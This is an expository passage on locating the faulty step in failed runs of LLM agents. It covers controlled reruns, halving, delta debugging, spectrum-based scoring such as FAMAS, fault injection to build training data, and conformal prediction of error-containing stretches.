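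The agent's first four runs left three possible fault sets: delete, overwrite, or both. If the run with the added deletion succeeds, delete is not faulty and only overwrite can explain the failures. If it fails, delete is faulty and overwrite might be too, so the developer needs one more run, with an overwrite and no deletion. The developer can therefore identify the fault set with at most two chosen runs, whereas even a million more ordinary runs would not settle it.

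Runs designed by the developer can also show that a step is a symptom of failure rather than a cause. For example, if the agent searches for missing files only after a deletion that makes the run fail, the search never appears in a successful run. The developer can insert the search into a successful run, and if the run still succeeds, the search does not itself cause failure.

To compare runs with and without an added step, the developer must be able to restore the agent's environment to its state just before that step, then decide what happens afterwards. If the added step deletes a file, for example, and the agent continues freely, it may respond with a search, and the two runs then differ in two steps. Replaying the original later steps avoids this, but those steps may make no sense once the file is missing. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses such pairs to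 measure how much harm an error does. It gives a tool a wrong argument in a valid format, then compares the run with a clean run of the same task.

### When chance affects the outcome

Suppose that a run without any fault still fails 10% of the time, and that one in 20 of the steps a developer tests is faulty. The developer tests each step with a pair of runs, one without the step and one with it, and blames the step if only the run with it fails. A faulty step that always causes failure produces this result in 90% of pairs, and a clean step produces it in 9% (0.9 × 0.1). Among 1,000 tested steps, the developer would therefore blame 45 of the 50 faulty ones and about 86 of the 950 clean ones, so about two thirds of the blamed steps would be clean. If the run with the step is done three times and fails every time, the probability that the step is faulty rises to 98%.

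Faults that only sometimes cause failure take more repetitions. To distinguish a 60% success rate from a 90% one at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the developer needs about 30 runs with the step and 30 without it. Distinguishing 80% from 90% takes about 200 of each.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes this approach, replacing a step with new samples from the agent's own policy and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule and counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If a rerun from a clean step succeeds by luck 20% of the time, trying five replacements gives a 67% chance of blaming that step.

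Recording can remove some of the randomness from reruns. According to *Chronicle* (2026), running an agent again rarely reproduces the trajectory that failed, so its software saves the replies of models and tools and reuses them. It reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times. A developer can then change one component and take the rest from the record. This is a fair test only if the change wouldn't have altered the recorded replies.

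### Halving the suspects

Suppose a failed run has 64 steps, exactly one of which is faulty, and the developer has a good substitute for each. They keep the first 32 steps, replace the others and run the task again. If the rerun fails, the fault is among the steps they kept, and if it succeeds, the fault is among those they replaced. Each rerun halves the number of steps that could be faulty, so six reruns find the fault, while testing the steps one at a time could take 63.

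This is adaptive group testing, in which the tester chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results. No method can guarantee an answer in fewer than six reruns, because five reruns can produce only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of outcomes. For one faulty type among 200, halving takes eight reruns, compared with about 42 ordinary runs. Halving needs fewer runs because both outcomes of each test are about equally likely.

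Halving also works when there are several faults, if each can cause a failure by itself. With 64 steps, the developer finds one fault in six reruns, replaces it permanently, checks whether the run still fails, and repeats. Finding three faults this way takes at most 21 reruns. Even a developer who knew there were three would need at least 16.

The method depends on several conditions:

- The runs must be repeatable. If chance reverses each result 10% of the time, all six results are correct only 53% of the time. Repeating each rerun five times and taking the majority raises this to 95%, but takes 30 reruns.
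- The developer must know that each substitute is good and that it works with the steps around it. An edit can't follow a substitute that no longer creates the file.
- A substitute must not repair earlier damage. If the developer replaces a harmless search with a command that restores the deleted file, the run succeeds and the search looks guilty. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores diagnoses by whether a change based on them works, acknowledges that an effective change need not mark the earliest cause.

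### Removing steps instead of replacing them

Halving doesn't work when two steps are harmful only together, because each half may succeed on its own. Delta debugging (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) can handle such combinations. It removes steps, so it needs no substitutes for them. *DDOR* (2026) traces the idea to the problem of explaining why a program that used to pass a test now fails it. The developer searches the differences between the two versions for the ones that cause the failure.

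*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm, ddmin, which can be applied to the steps of a failed run.

1. Split the steps into two parts and run each part alone. If one fails, discard the other and start again with the part that failed.
2. If neither fails, remove each part in turn and run what remains. If the remainder still fails, continue with that.
3. If this doesn't help either, split the steps into twice as many parts and repeat, until each part is a single step.

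Suppose a run has eight steps, and it connects to the live database at step 3 and runs the clean-up script at step 6. Neither half of the run fails alone, so the algorithm splits the run into quarters. It removes steps 1 and 2, then steps 7 and 8, then step 4, then step 5, and the failure remains after each removal. It stops with steps 3 and 6, after testing 16 different subsets. The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any one of the remaining steps makes the failure disappear.

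*SkillReducer* (2026) states the algorithm for monotone tests. For an agent, monotonicity means that adding steps to a failing run can never make it succeed. The standard assumption implies monotonicity, but monotonicity does not hold for an agent that repairs its own errors. Without it, the algorithm's result is still 1-minimal, but removing two steps at once might leave a smaller set that also fails.

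*VERSE* (2026) applies a similar reduction to coding agents. It replays a subset of the agent's commands and edits in a fresh copy of the project, and accepts the subset only if it fails the same tests as the full run. Of 235 accepted subsets, 230 contain at least one of the agent's edits and the other five contain none. In those five, the agent may have failed because of something it didn't do. A task to fix a bug starts with a failing test, so if the agent never fixes the bug, removing all of its steps leaves the same failure. Delta debugging can find harmful actions by removing steps, but this doesn't identify a step the agent failed to take.

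### Running the same task again

A developer who can't edit a run may still be able to repeat the task and compare the results. Software engineers do something similar in spectrum-based fault localization. They record which parts of a program each test uses, then give each part a suspiciousness score. One such score, Kulczynski2, is

S = ½ × (f/F + f/(f + s)),

where f is the number of failed runs that contain the part, s is the number of successful runs that contain it, and F is the total number of failed runs. It averages the share of failures that contain the part and the share of runs with the part that fail.

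Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and fails four times. The table gives the scores of three of its actions.

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a vague query | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.90 |
| Make a plan | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0.70 |
| Open a certain file | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.63 |

Elimination would rule out the vague search because it appears in one successful trajectory, leaving the file as the only candidate of the three, but the score ranks the search first.

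*Who is Introducing the Failure?* builds its method, FAMAS, on this formula. It reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups descriptions that mean the same thing. FAMAS then adjusts the score for how often an action recurs within a run and how large a part it plays in its agent's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method identified the exact step.

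| Method | Short runs | Long runs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, given the correct answer | 25.5 | 7.0 | 19.7 |
| Kulczynski2 alone | 19.8 | 24.1 | 21.2 |
| FAMAS | 23.8 | 41.4 | 29.3 |

The gain is large on long runs, but on short ones FAMAS does slightly worse than GPT-4o given the correct answer. The adjustments account for much of the gain, and the paper compares their settings on the same 184 runs, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers also had to rebuild the agent systems to rerun them, and the rebuilt systems may have behaved differently from the originals.

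FAMAS takes an average of 38 minutes for a short run and about four hours for a long one, and spends most of that time rerunning the task and processing the logs. Using five reruns instead of 20 lowers the number of correct answers from 54 to an average of 46, which may be acceptable.

Repeating one task keeps differences between tasks from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't separate steps that the agent always takes together. Delete and overwrite would still have equal scores after 20 reruns, and so would a fault and a symptom that always follows it. The reruns may also include no successes to compare with, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20. With only failures, the second half of the formula is 1 for every action, so a harmless plan that occurs in every run ties with the fault. A version of FAMAS that used another formula, Tarantula, found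 only 2.2% of the steps, which the paper attributes mainly to Tarantula's reliance on successful runs.

### Asking an expert about a few steps

An expert can tell two steps apart by labelling them, without rerunning anything, which helps when a run involved payments, emails or other actions that nobody should repeat. *Multiple-Instance Active Learning* (Settles, Craven and Ray, 2008) proposes a way to use fewer such labels, in which a learner starts with bag labels and can then select instances in positive bags to be labelled.

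For the coding agent, the developer could ask an expert whether a particular deletion was faulty. If the expert says no, overwriting must be the fault. If the expert says yes, a second question about an overwrite would show whether overwriting is also a fault. Asking about a read would not help, because reads are clean in all three remaining fault sets. A good question divides the remaining candidates as evenly as possible.

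Expert answers are expensive and sometimes wrong, as the labelling of Who&When showed. Answering a question about one step could take an expert less time than searching the whole run, but it may still require reading much of the log.

### Injecting faults into successful runs

Researchers can also create labelled failures from successful runs. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrupts one step of a successful run and lets the agents continue. If the run then fails, it labels the corrupted step as the fault.

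They label natural failures by the reverse procedure. A language model that has seen the correct solution proposes a correction to each step in turn, and the first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the fault. The published algorithm reruns each correction only once, so luck can affect these labels too. If the fault is at step 10 and a rerun from each earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the procedure has a 61% chance of labelling an earlier step as the fault.

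The two procedures produced more than 2,000 labelled failures, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows, for this model and two others, the percentage of Who&When runs in which the model found the exact step without seeing the correct answer.

| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| The same model after training | 37.3 | 20.7 |
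| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8 | 19.0 |

Training on the generated labels therefore raised a small model to about the level of a much larger one from 2025.

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 9,533 failures by injecting errors into runs that had succeeded with the randomness turned off, so that they could attribute any new failure to the injection. Between 34% and 77% of injections caused a failure, depending on the agent system. They discarded the injections that did not, so the data set contains no errors from which the agents recovered.

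The labels in *Aegis* record which agents made which kinds of error, but not at which step. The runs also contain an average of 2.6 injected errors. A failure shows that at least one of them did harm, but the labels mark them all as responsible, so some of the ambiguity of a bag label remains.

Kong and colleagues also trained a small multiple-instance network, which treats each run as a bag of turns and weights the turns by attention. On Who&When, its F1 score for identifying the responsible agent was 8.4%, compared with 51.1% for a 14-billion-parameter language model trained on the same data. The network's text encoder is much smaller than the language model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the multiple-instance approach.

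### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

A model trained on injected faults could learn to recognise the injection instead of the fault. Kong and colleagues' language model kept improving on injected failures with more training, but its results on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then declined. They think it had begun to learn the style of the synthetic errors.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing GPT-4.1 with a classifier that uses only word frequencies. On natural failures, GPT-4.1 is right 54.5% of the time and the word classifier 20.0%, but on injected failures the word classifier does better. Part of this difference arises because the injected and natural failures come from different kinds of task. In a larger comparison limited to agent tasks, the word classifier finds 64.2% of injected errors, while a classifier that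 uses only the structure of each turn finds 44.6%. The word classifier has no such advantage on natural errors, so injected errors seem to be detectable from their wording.

Injected faults can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares injected faults in data-processing tasks with ten real incidents and finds no overlap between their categories. Almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message. Three language models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models are too few to show that rankings usually carry over.

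Injected errors can match natural ones much more closely in a narrow task. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that its injected multiplication errors included nearly all the errors the models made on their own. Arithmetic errors are easier to imitate than an agent's misunderstanding of what a user wanted.

### Returning a stretch of steps

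When the evidence doesn't single out one step, a method can return several, along with how often such a set contains the fault. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to calibrate how many steps to return. They return a continuous stretch of the run because it is easier to inspect than scattered steps and gives a clear point from which to restart the agent.

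One version returns the beginning of the run, up to some step:

1. A language model gives every step a suspicion score. The score of a prefix is the sum of its steps' scores, divided by the length of the run.
2. For each failed run with a marked error, the method calculates the score of the prefix that ends at the error.
3. It sorts these scores and picks a threshold. With 99 marked runs and a target of 80%, the threshold is the 80th lowest score.
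4. For a new failed run, it returns the longest prefix whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 marked ones, the score of the prefix that ends at its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, and whenever it is, the returned prefix contains the error. The argument holds however poor the suspicion scores are, although poor scores can make the prefix longer. A target of 80% needs at least 4 marked runs, and a target of 95% needs at least 19.

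On Who&When, with a target of 80%, this version removes 31% of a run on average, so a developer with a 50-step run would still have about 35 steps to check. Even this reduction may not come from the content of the steps. If every step had the same score, the method would return the same fraction of every run, and the marked errors in Who&When tend to come early.

Results on mathematical tasks also suggest that position matters more than content. Feng and colleagues compared a scorer that picks the right step 73% of the time with one that does no better than chance. On one set of runs with mostly early errors, the prefix method removed 65% of the steps with the good scorer and 64% with the poor one. They present this as an advantage because the method doesn't need a good scorer. On the same runs, ordinary conformal prediction, which can return scattered steps, removed 78% of the steps with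 the good scorer and 21% with the poor one.

Other versions remove steps from the start of the run, which works better when errors tend to come late, or from both ends, which works better when they tend to come in the middle. In a test of automatic recovery, agents succeeded in 68% to 77% of runs when restarted from the beginning of the returned stretch, and in 67% to 76% when restarted from the single most suspicious step. The guarantee therefore made little practical difference in that test.

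The guarantee is an average over failed runs, so it may hold overall while failing for one kind of task. It also applies to the error that annotators marked and assumes one such error per run. Repairing the agent can invalidate the guarantee, because the remaining failures may differ from those in the calibration set. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be in a different task, where language models answer questions after seeing other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%.
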